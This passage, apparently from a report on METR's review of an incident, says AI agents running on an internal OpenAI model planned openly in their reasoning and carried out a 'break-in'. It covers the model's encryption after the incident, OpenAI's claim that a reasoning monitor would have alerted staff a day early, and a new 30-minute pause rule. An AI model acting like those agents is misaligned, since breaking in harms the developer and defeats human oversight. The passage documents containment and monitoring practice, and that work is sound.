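METR also couldn't run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said its own researchers no longer had access either. This was a sensible precaution, but METR therefore couldn't replay the transcripts through the model to examine its activations, or test how it would respond to a changed situation. A developer that wants both containment and a full investigation would need a secure way to run the model under supervision.

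OpenAI says that the monitor it now uses to read agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI already knew the signs of this incident when it made the claim, and it gives no false alarm rate for the monitor. OpenAI now also expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.
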